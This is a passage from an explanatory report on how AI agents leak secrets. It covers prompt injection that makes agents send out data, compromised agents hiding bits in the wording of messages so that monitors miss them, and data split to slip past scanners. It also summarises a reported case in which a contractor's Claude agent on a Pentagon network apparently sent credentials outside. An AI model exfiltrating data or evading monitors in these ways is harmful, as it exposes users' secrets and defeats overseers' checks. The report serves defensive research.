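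*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) studies this problem in groups of agents. The researchers split a private fact across several agents so that no single agent could reveal it, and found that an adversary could infer it from individually harmless answers. They tested two defences. Having each agent consider what the questioner might be trying to infer reduced leakage but made the agents worse at answering harmless questions. Having them consult one another before answering balanced privacy and usefulness better. Both defences depend on agents recognising a dangerous combination. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, concludes that controls on individual steps do less to prevent leakage by combination than any other kind of leakage.

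### Models trained on several levels

Separate document stores don't protect secrets that a model has learned in training. If one model is trained on every compartment, a user may be able to extract facts from any of them with the right question. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs Unstructured, a company that prepares documents for these systems, said that "compartmentalization goes out the window" in that case. Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, described a dilemma in which a model trained on enough data to do its job learns too much.

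The cautious approach, following Denning's rule, is to give a trained model the combined label of its training data. A model trained on public text can then move up to a secret network, but one trained on secret reports can't move down to a less classified one.

Researchers have tried to relax this rule with adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) describes an earlier system, AdapterSwap, that keeps restricted knowledge in separate files by giving each access level its own adapter and loading only those the user is allowed to use. The paper itself trains one model to answer differently according to the user's role, which is simpler to run but puts all the knowledge in the same weights.

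*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) uses a secret key to select the adapter. Requests with the right key go to an adapter that can reveal private data. Other requests go to an adapter trained either on cleaned data or with a method that limits what it can learn from any single record, or both. The researchers tested this on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, using emails from the energy company Enron. Without the right key, attackers were much less accurate at inferring private details. This is useful for ordinary personal data, but making attackers less accurate is far from enough to justify putting top-secret training data within reach of uncleared users.

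If models at two classification levels run on the same machine, a hijacked agent at the higher level could signal to the lower one through its use of memory, as in Sandhu's example, without using the network. Running each level on its own machine removes this route.

### A software version of separation

A company can apply the same principle without building several networks. L3M requires separate processes for reading private data and sending data out. Each agent has a grant, which lists the files, tools and network addresses it may use. For each permission in the grant, L3M creates a token that only trusted code can make, and a tool can't act without the right token. An injected instruction therefore can't create a token, even if it changes what the model asks for.

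L3M enforces the rule when an agent builds and runs software in containers, which are isolated environments for programs. The work proceeds in three steps:

| Step | What it can read | Network access |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch | Public lists of the outside packages that the program needs | Yes |
| Build | The private source code and the downloaded packages | No |
| Run | The finished program | No |

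Once a step has read private source code, no later step in the same plan can use the network. If the build then needs another package, the plan fails instead of reconnecting. This resembles a one-way link, since public packages can enter the private environment but the source code can't leave through the network. Eisenach and colleagues proved that L3M's plans follow this rule, assuming the container software carries out each plan as written.

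They also describe a way to divide research between two agents. A private agent can read a company's source code and experiment logs but has no network access. A second agent can search a few indexes of research papers but can't see the company's files. The private agent sends the second agent a question, such as a request for recent advances in a training method, and gets back a summary.

L3M doesn't require this division, so a person can give one agent both the private files and full network access. Even with two agents, a hijacked private agent could hide data in the wording of the question it sends to the public agent. Eisenach and colleagues have proposed a way to measure how much information such messages carry but have not yet built it.

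Limiting an agent to approved websites is also weaker than cutting off its network access. An agent that can read a secret and send requests to even one approved site can put the secret in a request. It can also put the secret in an answer to its user, who may paste it somewhere else. Eisenach and colleagues say that their tokens don't control this route, and they exclude side channels. Their proofs cover individual checks, and they argue without proof that the checks work together safely.

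The only tests of L3M so far covered a broader set of restrictions than separating private data from the network, and the researchers did not test how that separation alone affects performance. They gave Claude Opus 5 up to three attempts at each of 37 programming tasks. It solved 59.5 percent in Claude Code with all permission checks turned off. In L3M, which the researchers had not tuned for performance, it solved 41.7 percent with access to a command shell, and 27.0 percent with only tools whose effects L3M could undo or limit in advance.

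### Use in the US military

The US Department of Defense already runs commercial models on classified networks. Anthropic's Claude was the first, after the company received approval in late 2024. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* says it works on top of existing software in tightly controlled parts of the classified environment, rather than as a roaming agent. It mainly summarises information and has no connection to systems that can launch weapons. These limits reduce what a document containing injected instructions could make the model do, adding to the protection of the isolated network.

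On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, SpaceX, Reflection and, later that day, Oracle. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), the approvals cover Impact Level 6 (networks for secret data) and Impact Level 7, a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. Some of the companies were still finalising their contracts, and the Pentagon gave no dates for when the models would be available. Approval determines where a model may run, but the risk of a leak also depends on which tools the model can call there and what it can pass to a guard.

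GenAI.mil, the department's own platform, started in December 2025 for unclassified work. More than a million people had used it by April 2026, when German reported that it was still a simple chatbot with no access to top-secret libraries. The department told German that it wanted AI tools at all classification levels.

Separating systems by classification level depends on documents being classified correctly. In October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial, to begin within six months, of a set of AI tools called the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME). *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that if the trial succeeds, ACME will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions, which specially designated officials have historically made. An earlier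 notice described a manual process with high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages.

Josh Wallin, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that automation could correct some human mistakes, and that most of the information is probably not very sensitive. But he warned that AI could also misclassify documents faster, and that an adversary could piece together secrets from many declassified fragments. Putting a secret document on an unclassified network by mistake defeats the separation, because every safeguard there treats the document as harmless. If a language model decides how to classify a document, someone could try to influence it with instructions hidden in the text.

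Later that month WIRED reported a possible leak from a Pentagon system. *Accenture contractor's Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (Constantin, 2026) summarises WIRED's account, in which a contractor working for the consulting company Accenture connected the system to a personal Claude Code account and the agent ran for two months. The contractor had given the agent login details so that it could write code and set up cloud servers, but these also gave it administrative access. The agent then appears to have sent the login details, other passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture says an independent investigation found no merit in the allegations.

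The system was on NIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for unclassified information, which is heavily secured but connected to the internet. The system held "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive enough to need review before release. If the account is correct, one agent had both sensitive data and internet access, the combination that L3M's rule forbids. Separate secret and top-secret networks don't prevent that on an unclassified network. The website had a flaw that could let hackers steer a coding agent into stealing credentials, but Constantin describes no one using it against this agent, so the case doesn't show that a prompt injection took place. Nor does it show that an attacker can get data out of a classified network.

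## Which signals can still leak when every message is checked?

An outsider can learn a secret from an agent without receiving a message that contains it. The secret may affect how the agent words a harmless message, which web page it opens or how long a reply takes. The secret may also leave in a background request that nobody checks. Labels miss some of these signals, and so do destination lists, which limit the addresses an agent may contact, and content scanners, which search outgoing text for secrets.

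In *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue for judging an agent's privacy by what outsiders can observe rather than by where it stores its secrets. They used one method to compare leaks of private data from memory, document retrieval and tools. An attacker who sent the right questions could extract nearly everything an agent retrieved from its memory. Retrieved documents leaked often, but usually only in part. Leaks through tools depended heavily on whether the attacker could see the tools' inputs and outputs.

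The table sorts the remaining signals by what the outsider sees.

| What the outsider sees | Destination list | Content scanner | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A network request hidden from the user | Stops it unless the address is approved | Misses it if it reads only the reply, or if the data is split up | Stop it if every request goes through the policy engine |
| The wording of a permitted message | Misses it because the recipient is approved | Misses it because the text looks ordinary | Miss it once someone has approved the release |
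| The choice, order or absence of actions | Misses it on approved sites, and can't block a missing request | Misses it because no text contains the secret | Miss it if the policy allows browsing |
| The timing, size and number of messages | Misses it because an eavesdropper isn't the destination | Misses it because it reads only content | Miss it because they apply to data, not to traffic |

In the published tests, hidden network requests leaked data only when an attacker had tampered with something the agent read. Timing and size leak data in normal use, and wording and actions can leak it with or without tampering.

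### Network requests the user never sees

When a user mentions a web address, many assistants automatically fetch the page and add its title and description to the conversation. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) tested whether instructions hidden in a page could make an agent send out data while giving the user a normal reply. Their agent used Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, and had sensitive data in its context. The user always asked for a summary of the page. The researchers ran 30 trials of each of 16 combinations of where the instructions were hidden and how the data left.

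The study measured the attack's success by monitoring network traffic. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs (88 percent). In 95 percent of those 423 runs, the reply gave no sign of the contact, so a scanner that read only the replies would have missed the leak. In another 120 runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted that server.

Scanning each request separately can also miss leaks, because an attacker can have the agent split the data into pieces that look harmless on their own. Splitting the data was less reliable with such a small model. The agent contacted the attacker's server in about 77 percent of these runs, compared with 99 percent when it sent everything at once.

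The researchers then tried several defences against one version of the attack, with 30 runs each:

| Defence | Runs in which the agent reached the attacker's server |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Markers around web content | 100% |
| Instruction to ignore commands in web content | 66.7% |
| Markers and instruction | 56.7% |
| Destination list | 0% |
| Scanner for words such as "password" | 0% |
| Scanner for random-looking text | 0% |

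The destination list contained only four addresses, and the attacker's was not one of them. Lan and colleagues warn that a real attacker could send data through a compromised site on the list or an approved site that forwards requests elsewhere. The scanner results are hard to interpret because the agent tried to send data in 23.3 percent of runs with the first scanner and in none with the second, although both worked outside the model and should not have changed its behaviour.

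The test favoured the attacker, since the agent had only minimal instructions and the secret was already in its context, so the 88 percent is not an estimate for current products. A label policy would block these requests, as in the GitHub case, but only if the system also labelled the automatic previews. A preview feature that fetches pages by itself may bypass the policy engine.

### The wording of a permitted message

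In *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) asked what a monitor can learn by reading every message between two agents. In their test, one agent reads an incident report and tells another which of 16 routes the incident should take. The report also contains administrative details that the recipient doesn't need, and the researchers chose one bit of those details as the secret.

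A simple example shows the difficulty. An honest agent sends the correct route and the result of a coin toss. A compromised agent sends the correct route and the secret bit. If the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 for each new report, both agents produce

Pr(0 | route) = Pr(1 | route) = ½.

The monitor can't tell them apart, however many messages it reads, unless it has access to the secret behind each one. Tests of noninterference have a similar problem.

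In a test with Qwen2.5 1.5B and 64 invented reports, a compromised agent had the model write several ordinary messages and used a secret bit to choose which one to send. The recipient knew the selection rule and recovered the bit in all 8,192 test rounds. The compromised agent still chose the right route 98.60 percent of the time, compared with 98.90 percent for the honest agent.

General-purpose monitors did no better than chance. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a monitor that knew the selection rule scored 0.645 on single messages and 0.972 on groups of 16. A more careful version of the attack kept the overall statistics of the messages almost unchanged and still conveyed the bit in 97.7 percent of rounds. Against this version, the same monitor scored only 0.540 on groups of 16. Both attacks require control of the software that runs the sending agent, which an attacker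 usually can't get through a hidden instruction.

The honest agent leaked as well. Its instructions forbade it to disclose the administrative details, but 18.8 percent of its messages stated at least one. A scanner could catch these disclosures if it were given the values to look for. Huang and colleagues caution that exact-match searches miss other disclosures useful to an attacker.

Replacing free text with a fixed format removed almost all of the leak. Ordinary code converted each message into one of 16 standard route names or a rejection, without changing any routing decision. The recipient then guessed the bit correctly 49.95 percent of the time, no better than chance. Pandey and colleagues proved that if the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 for every route, a message can reveal at most 2ε bits about it, where ε is the share of incidents sent to the wrong route. In this test, the limit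 was about 0.028 bits. A compromised agent can leak more only by making more routing mistakes. This method doesn't help when the recipient needs free text.

### Which pages an agent opens

A website owner can see which pages an agent requests, and the agent chooses those pages based on what its user wants to know. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks why influenza can be deadlier than COVID-19 among children. A website offers the agent one link on clinical outcomes and another on biological mechanisms. The agent opens the second, and the owner learns what the agent is researching even though the request contains nothing private.

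The researchers compared six signals that a website owner could use to work out which of four topics an agent was interested in. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

| Signal | Trials with a visible signal | Correct inferences from those signals |
|---|---|---|
| Which page the agent opened | 98.7% | 93.8% |
| Whether it made a request | 95.8% | 89.6% |
| How many requests it made | 90.2% | 73.5% |
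| The order of its requests | 94.1% | 67.9% |
| How much of a file it downloaded | 41.5% | 62.4% |
| How long it waited | 87.3% | 58.6% |

They then tested the strongest signal on four agents, each with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The tasks were 500 StackExchange questions and 378 conversation turns based on 26 user profiles. The attack produced a usable trail in 94 percent of the question trials and 83 percent of the conversation trials. From these trails, the researchers reconstructed the main concepts in the questions with an F1 score of 0.89, and personal facts about the users with a score of 0.80. F1 combines accuracy and completeness, and 1 is perfect. When they replaced one agent's choices with random ones, its score on the questions fell from 0.81 to 0.10, so the information came from the choices.

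To cause this leak, an attacker has to get a link to their own website onto a page that the agent reads. The researchers used trial runs to find pages the agents were likely to visit and planted links on 2,600 of them. A real attacker would have to predict which pages the agents would visit and find a way to add links to them.

Four existing defences, including a version of FIDES, lowered the scores by at most 0.03. In the FIDES test, the researchers labelled the user's question and other private context as confidential. A strict permitted-readers policy would stop the leak by barring an agent that had read this material from contacting any public website, but the agent then couldn't do research on the web. The agents in the test kept browsing, so the policy must have allowed such requests. The result shows that labels give little protection once a policy permits browsing. By default, FIDES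 treats the user's request as public, so it wouldn't count this disclosure as a leak.

Liang and colleagues propose that an agent download everything a page links to, whatever the user asked, and then choose among the local copies. If it needs more pages, it mixes those requests with decoys. This lowered the attacker's F1 score on the StackExchange questions from 0.89 to 0.39 and required 4.3 times as many page downloads. The attacker still found 91 percent of the true concepts, but only 29 percent of its guesses were right. The researchers tested the defence against the original attack, but an attacker who knew about the defence might filter out some of the decoys.

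### What network traffic reveals

An internet provider can learn what an agent is researching without planting anything. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) examines agents that run on the user's own computer and visit 70 to 140 domains for each question. Encryption hides the pages but often not the domain names, and a series of visits to the websites of clinics and support forums can reveal a question about reproductive health. From the domains and the timing of the visits, the researchers recovered over 73 percent of the content of users' questions, by their own measure of similarity, and over several sessions they inferred up to 19 of 32 personal traits. When Liang and colleagues adapted this method to their own data, it identified the broad subject of a question fairly well (an F1 score of 0.73) but nearly failed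 on personal traits (0.08), so the trait result may not hold for other users.

Running an agent locally keeps the user's questions from the AI company but exposes the agent's browsing to the internet provider, whereas a cloud agent browses from the company's servers. Jeong and colleagues assume that the user has no virtual private network (VPN) and that the domain names are unencrypted. The defences they tried, such as adding decoy questions or visiting a narrower range of sites, made the attack 29 percent less effective on average.

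Conversations with a model also leave a pattern. Most services send a reply in small pieces as the model writes it. Encryption hides the text, but

size of encrypted piece = size of original piece + a constant,

so an eavesdropper sees a series of sizes and delays. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether this pattern reveals the topic. The two Microsoft researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions and trained classifiers to pick out the topic from the encrypted traffic. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 97 percent on a standard measure of how well it finds the target cases.

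They also projected that, for 17 models, an eavesdropper could find at least a fifth of the conversations about money laundering with no false alarms if only one conversation in 10,000 were on that topic. But the test was too small to rule out false alarms. Even if the classifier had flagged none of the 11,716 unrelated conversations, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3/11,716, or about 0.026 percent. At that rate, there would be two or three false alarms for every real case, whether or not the classifier caught it. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post on the same work, describes these figures as projections limited by the amount and variety of the data.

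McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI released fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft added text of random length to each piece of a reply to disguise its size, and Mistral made a similar change. Some other providers declined to act or didn't respond. On Microsoft's version of GPT-4o-mini, the padding lowered the classifier's score only from 97.5 to 92.9 percent. Microsoft no longer considers the attack a practical risk, but McDonald and Bar Or note that better attacks could change this.

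Random padding doesn't hide timing. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded encrypted traffic between teams of agents and the model they used. A classifier was 85 to 86 percent accurate at identifying which of ten kinds of task a team was doing. Without size information, it was still right 54 to 59 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Traffic from a single agent was enough for 66.5 to 78 percent accuracy. A real eavesdropper would do worse, because the classifier only had to choose among known categories and the model ran on the researchers' own server, without ordinary network noise.

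*Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026) describes the same weakness in defences for web browsing, where an eavesdropper can still use timing if only size is hidden, or size if only timing is hidden. Sending packets of one size at a constant rate would hide both, but would add substantial delay and use much more bandwidth. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) cites a strong defence that increased delays by 78 percent and raised bandwidth overhead to 135 percent on Tor, a network for anonymous browsing.

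### Who can observe these signals

Anyone can run a website, so a website owner is the easiest of these observers to imagine. But the owner sees only the requests that reach that site, and first has to attract the agent to it.

A network eavesdropper sees much more traffic but needs access to the connection between the user and the service. Internet providers, employers, governments and people on the same Wi-Fi network often have this access, but a criminal in another country usually doesn't. Microsoft is most concerned about oppressive governments looking for people who discuss protests or banned material.

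Another customer of the same AI service may need only an account to infer what other people have asked it. Services reuse earlier work when a new prompt resembles a previous one, which makes the reply faster. McDonald and Bar Or describe a 2024 study in which Zheng and colleagues showed that an attacker could infer other customers' prompts by sending guesses and timing the replies. The attacker's requests must reach the same machine as the victim's, and the guesses must be close to the real prompt. A provider can prevent this by not sharing stored work between customers, though replies would then be slower.

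## How many bits can escape, and what would a strict limit demand?

The number of bits an agent can leak about a secret is limited both by how much it has read about the secret and by how much its visible outputs can carry. If the agent can only choose from a short fixed menu, the limit can be low enough to protect an encryption key for several days, but a single choice can still reveal a yes-or-no fact. A strict limit must also count everything else an outsider can see, including whether and when the agent sends a message and how long the message is.

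### Measuring a leak in bits

Entropy measures how uncertain an outsider is about a secret before seeing anything. If the secret X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

When N values are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ N bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, a random four-digit PIN has log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits, and a random 128-bit encryption key has 128 bits. Unequal odds lower the entropy. If one person in a hundred has an illness, whether a given patient has it has only 0.08 bits of entropy, because guessing "no" is nearly always right.

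Mutual information measures how much an observation Y reduces that uncertainty:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X | Y) is the average entropy left after seeing Y. In the earlier example of an agent that posts a message only when sales are above 10 million, suppose that higher and lower sales are equally likely. Anyone watching the channel learns 1 bit. If the agent gets it wrong a quarter of the time in each direction, 0.81 bits of uncertainty remain and the watcher learns only 0.19 bits.

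Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can achieve:

C = max I(X; Y).

A channel that reliably delivers one of four symbols has a capacity of 2 bits per use, and the error-prone sales message has a capacity of 0.19 bits. A defender needs to know the capacity because an attacker can choose how to use the channel. An agent's ordinary messages may reveal very little about a secret, but a hijacked agent could send much more through the same channel.

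Noise lowers the capacity but doesn't stop a patient attacker. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* (Proctor and Neumann, 1992) describes a channel that delivers one bit about every 17 minutes, with a quarter of the bits wrong. A sender who repeats the answer to a yes-or-no question for about five hours can make the receiver 99 percent sure of it.

### An agent cannot leak more than it has read

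The data-processing inequality is a theorem that processing data can't add information about its source. If a secret S affects an agent's output O only through what the agent has read, R, then

I(S; O) ≤ I(S; R).

The inequality holds however the agent summarises, translates or encrypts the data. An agent that has read 64 bytes of a payroll file can't reveal more than 64 bytes (512 bits) about it, even if it writes a million words afterwards. A label can only mark those words as derived from payroll data, whereas the inequality limits how much payroll data they can contain.

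The word "only" matters because an agent may have other sources. The model may have learned the secret in training, or the agent may work it out from records that nobody marked as sensitive. For example, an agent that never opens a patient's medical file can infer an illness from pharmacy orders. A count of the bytes read from medical files would miss that leak, for the same reason that labels miss facts that are harmless separately but reveal a secret together.

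Eisenach and colleagues apply the inequality to their pair of research agents, in which a private agent reads the source code and a public agent searches the web. Let S be the source code, M everything the private agent sends to the public one, E everything the public agent sends out, and Z the public information. If M always has a fixed length of k bytes, then

I(S; E | Z) ≤ I(S; M | Z) ≤ 8k bits.

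The public agent can fetch thousands of pages without raising this limit. But if M can vary in length, its length carries information. The limit also fails if it leaves out signals that the private agent can send through the timing or number of its messages, or through a shared file. L3M's permissions separate the two agents but don't guarantee that the limit holds.

### Why an average can mislead

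Mutual information is an average over everything that might happen, and an attacker may care more about the chance of guessing the secret. In 2009 Geoffrey Smith proposed measuring that chance in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*. His measure, min-entropy leakage, is

L = log₂ (V_after / V_before),

where V_before is the chance of guessing the secret in one try before seeing the output, and V_after is the average chance afterwards. A leakage of 10 bits makes a correct guess 1,024 times as likely.

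An example adapted from Smith's paper shows how far the two measures can differ. Two programs each hold a random 128-bit key. One always publishes the same 17 bits of its key. The other publishes the whole key if it ends in three zero bits, which happens one time in eight, and otherwise publishes only the number 1.

| Program | Mutual information | Chance of guessing the key afterwards | Min-entropy leakage |
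|---|---|---|---|
| Always publishes 17 bits | 17 bits | 1 in 2¹¹¹ | 17 bits |
| Publishes the whole key one time in eight | 16.2 bits | 1 in 8 | 125 bits |

An attacker has a one in eight chance of getting the key from the program that sometimes publishes everything, and practically no chance of getting it from the other program. Yet the first program looks slightly safer when leakage is measured by mutual information.

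Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, use a standard result, Fano's inequality, to turn mutual information into a limit on guessing. For a secret with K equally likely values,

chance of a wrong guess ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ K.

With 16.2 bits of leakage about a 128-bit key, an attacker can guess the key correctly at most 13.4 percent of the time. The program in the table comes close to that limit, at 12.5 percent. An average leak of about 16 bits can therefore come from a program that occasionally reveals the whole key.

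The same problem arises with a short secret, such as whether a patient has the rare illness. That secret has an entropy of 0.08 bits, so a limit of 0.1 bits per patient, measured as mutual information, would let the agent disclose every diagnosis.

Counting the possible outputs avoids this trap. If an agent can produce only N different outputs, then

V_after ≤ N × V_before,

because each output leads the attacker to one best guess, and none of those guesses was more likely than V_before to begin with. The figure log₂ N therefore limits both mutual information and min-entropy leakage, however likely the different secrets are.

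### Counting bytes and choices

Eisenach and colleagues propose keeping two running totals for each kind of data, such as payroll. One counts the bytes of payroll data that an agent has read, and the other counts all the bytes it has sent since it began reading payroll data. The leak is then at most

min(total bytes read, total bytes sent).

Suppose an agent has read 64 bytes of private data and sends two requests of 50 bytes each. It can have leaked at most 64 bytes, because that is all it read. To calculate this limit, the system must take the smaller of the total bytes read and the total bytes sent. If it took the smaller figure for each request separately and added the results, it would get 100 bytes.

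Every outgoing message counts in full against every kind of private data the agent has read, since any part of the message could hide any of that data. The system treats incoming data as non-public if no rule covers it. When one agent writes to another, the recipient inherits the sender's record of what it has read, so splitting a job among several agents doesn't evade the limit. A saved file carries its own count, tied to a cryptographic fingerprint of its contents. If someone changes the file, the fingerprint no longer matches and the system treats the whole file as non-public.

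The limit on bytes read is useful when an agent sees a small part of something large. An agent that reads 64 bytes of a customer database can't leak the rest. The limit doesn't help with an encryption key, because a 128-bit key is only 16 bytes long and an agent that has read it may leak all of it in one short email.

Making the private agent choose from a menu limits what it can send much more tightly. In the proposed design, the private agent sends an opening request, and the public agent does the research and returns N options. The private agent replies with the number of one option, which carries at most log₂ N bits. With 256 options, the reply carries at most one byte, no matter how many secret files the private agent read. The opening request also counts towards the total leak, and the recipient must already know what each option means. If the private agent uses secret data to write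 the options, their full text counts too.

This accounting is only a design. So far, L3M can limit quantities such as the number of model calls.

FIDES partly applies the same idea by ranking answer types from yes or no to free text. Costa and colleagues point out that low-capacity answers are a poor way to smuggle data out as well as instructions in. But the ranking doesn't account for the number of answers. When FIDES combines two yes/no labels, the result is still a yes/no label, although the two answers together can carry 2 bits. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one item from a million, so a policy that allows them needs to count them as well as check their type.

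### A worked budget

Suppose an assistant arranges meetings with people outside a company. Ordinary code restricts its messages to one of four meeting slots, sent ten times a day at fixed times. The assistant can read all the user's files, and an attacker has hijacked it and receives its messages. Each message carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so the assistant can leak at most 20 bits a day.

| Secret | Size | Messages needed to send all of it | Shortest time |
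|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 128 bits | 64 | 6.4 days |
| Four-digit PIN | 13.3 bits | 7 | Less than a day |
| Yes-or-no medical fact | 1 bit | 1 | One message |

An attacker who can test guesses doesn't need the whole key, so the budget has to run out, or the key has to change, well before the last bit could escape. After four days the assistant could have leaked 80 bits, leaving 2⁴⁸ possible keys, which a computer testing a trillion keys a second could try in under five minutes. If the company replaced the key every three days, the assistant could leak at most 60 bits of each key, and trying the remaining possibilities at the same speed would take more than nine years.

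Short secrets leave no such margin. The PIN takes seven messages to send in full, but after six, a single guess could already be right 41 percent of the time (4⁶ / 10,000). The medical fact is only one bit, and each message can carry two. Even limiting the assistant to one yes-or-no message a year would not protect that fact. Only an output that doesn't depend on the fact can protect it, and a provably safe redaction has to meet the same standard.

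The assistant's choice of slot has to depend on the user's private calendar, so forbidding any leak would make it useless. But the designer can often remove choices that the task doesn't need. Ordinary code could always offer the earliest free slot, which would reveal something about the calendar but give a hijacked model no way to signal anything else. In Pandey and colleagues' routing test, each incident likewise had only one correct route, which kept the limit on the leak far below the 4 bits that a free choice among 16 routes could carry.

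### Is a slow leak acceptable?

The Orange Book, the US Department of Defense's 1985 standard for secure computers, treated a covert channel as high-capacity above 100 bits per second, roughly the speed of many computer terminals at the time. It considered channels below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings, and recommended that systems be able to log the use of any channel faster than one bit in ten seconds. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* later explained the requirements to manufacturers and evaluators.

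These rates are far too high to protect the secrets in the worked example:

| Rate | 128-bit key | Four-digit PIN | Yes-or-no fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | 1.3 seconds | 0.13 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| 1 bit per second | About 2 minutes | 13 seconds | 1 second |
| 1 bit in 10 seconds | About 21 minutes | About 2 minutes | 10 seconds |

The meeting assistant leaks at most 20 bits a day, which is 432 times slower than the rate at which the Orange Book recommended logging a covert channel, but it could still leak the PIN on its first day.

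The thresholds were a compromise, because slowing a covert channel often slows the computer for legitimate users too. According to Proctor and Neumann, systems with lower ratings had no limits on covert channels, and the rules covered timing channels only at the two highest ratings.

Proctor and Neumann objected to judging covert channels by their speed. They argued that security officers care whether a secret gets out as well as how fast. A channel so noisy that it carries a millionth of a bit per second would still deliver the answer to a yes-or-no question in about twelve days. They accepted slow leaks only in special cases, such as battlefield data that stops being secret before it could get out, or data whose loss an organisation can put a price on.

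They preferred to remove the channels. For example, a system can give each classification level a fixed share of a disk, so that one level can't signal to another by filling it up, though some of the disk then goes unused. They also recommended giving each level its own processors and sharing only specially built disks and network connections. An agent that must send answers outside is a harder problem, because some of the bits leak through messages it is supposed to send.

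### What a strict limit demands

Leaks add up. Kaneko and Baldwin use the chain rule of information theory to add up what an attacker learns from a series of replies, each of which may answer a question based on the earlier ones. If no reply can carry more than c bits, whatever came before, then n replies can carry at most

n × c bits.

To apply this limit, the designer has to fix the number of possible values for everything the outsider sees, and the system has to count every use.

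**Fixed menus.** Free text has too many possible values for a useful cap on leaked bits, so the agent must choose its output from a fixed menu. Ordinary code has to check that the choice is on the menu and replace anything else with a default. The menu must also cover any extra outputs that a model service may show, such as token probabilities or the model's reasoning. Kaneko and Baldwin tested attacks on seven models, including attempts to extract a developer's hidden instructions. The attacks took about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the answers, about a hundred when the service also showed token probabilities, and a few dozen when it showed the model's reasoning. The study measured how much the outputs revealed about whether an attack would succeed, not how many bits of a secret escaped, but its results suggest how much an extra output can help an attacker.

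**Fixed sizes and release times.** If an agent sends one message a day and can choose any minute of an eight-hour working day, the choice of minute alone can carry log₂ 480 ≈ 8.9 bits, more than four times as much as the choice among four meeting slots. Padding every message to the same length and sending it at a set time removes the signals carried by length and timing. The agent must also send a message at every set time. If the meeting assistant could stay silent, it would have five choices at each release instead of four, and its daily limit would rise from 20 to 23.2 bits.

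A strict limit requires exact control over when messages are sent. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) tested an agent that signalled through the gaps between messages. Rounding the send times to a grid left about a fifth of the channel open, while sending messages at a fixed interval, called constant-rate release, reduced the measured leak to zero. But the tested system enforces only a minimum interval, so an agent could still signal by waiting longer. To prevent this, the system must send filler when the agent has nothing to send. Constant-rate release also delays replies, which users of a chat assistant would notice.

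If an outsider can see how many times an agent failed before it succeeded, and the system allows up to r retries, that number can carry log₂(r + 1) bits. With three retries, that is 2 bits, as much as a choice of meeting slot. The system can count those bits against the budget or hide the failures. In a design by Eisenach and colleagues, a reader must answer "yes", "no" or "unclear", and every failure or timeout becomes "unclear". Each call can then carry at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, as long as an observer can't tell a timeout from an ordinary "unclear" by how long it took.

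**Budgets across sessions and recipients.** A budget that resets with each conversation doesn't limit the total leak, because an attacker can start another conversation. Separate budgets for each recipient fail if the recipients share what they receive. If ten of them each get 20 bits a day from the meeting assistant, together they can collect a 128-bit key in less than a day. The system needs one running total for each secret, covering everyone who might cooperate and lasting until the secret changes or no longer matters. When the budget runs out, the agent must stop sending anything that could depend on the secret. If the agent sends on a fixed schedule, when it stops reveals nothing about the secret, because it would have stopped then whatever the secret was.

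These rules suit an agent that confirms appointments or routes incidents. An agent that writes emails can't follow them, because even a short paragraph has more possible wordings than any useful budget allows.

### Measuring what gets past a monitor

Metere takes a less strict approach that still allows free text. A monitor checks every outgoing message and tries to destroy any data hidden in it. Metere assumes an attacker controls what the agent sends and when, but hasn't taken over the monitor or the computer it runs on. The monitor removes invisible characters, standardises spacing and the order of data fields, looks for passwords and similar credentials, and can replace words with standard synonyms. It makes images and sound slightly coarser unless they carry a digital signature from an approved program.

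The monitor also keeps a budget of suspicious bits for each destination. It estimates how much data a message might be hiding, deliberately erring on the high side, and delays or blocks further suspicious messages when the budget is empty. The budget refills at a set rate. If it starts with B bits and refills at r bits a day, an agent can leak up to

B + rt bits

in t days, even if the estimates are right. This slows the theft of a long secret, but unlike a fixed lifetime budget it never ends it.

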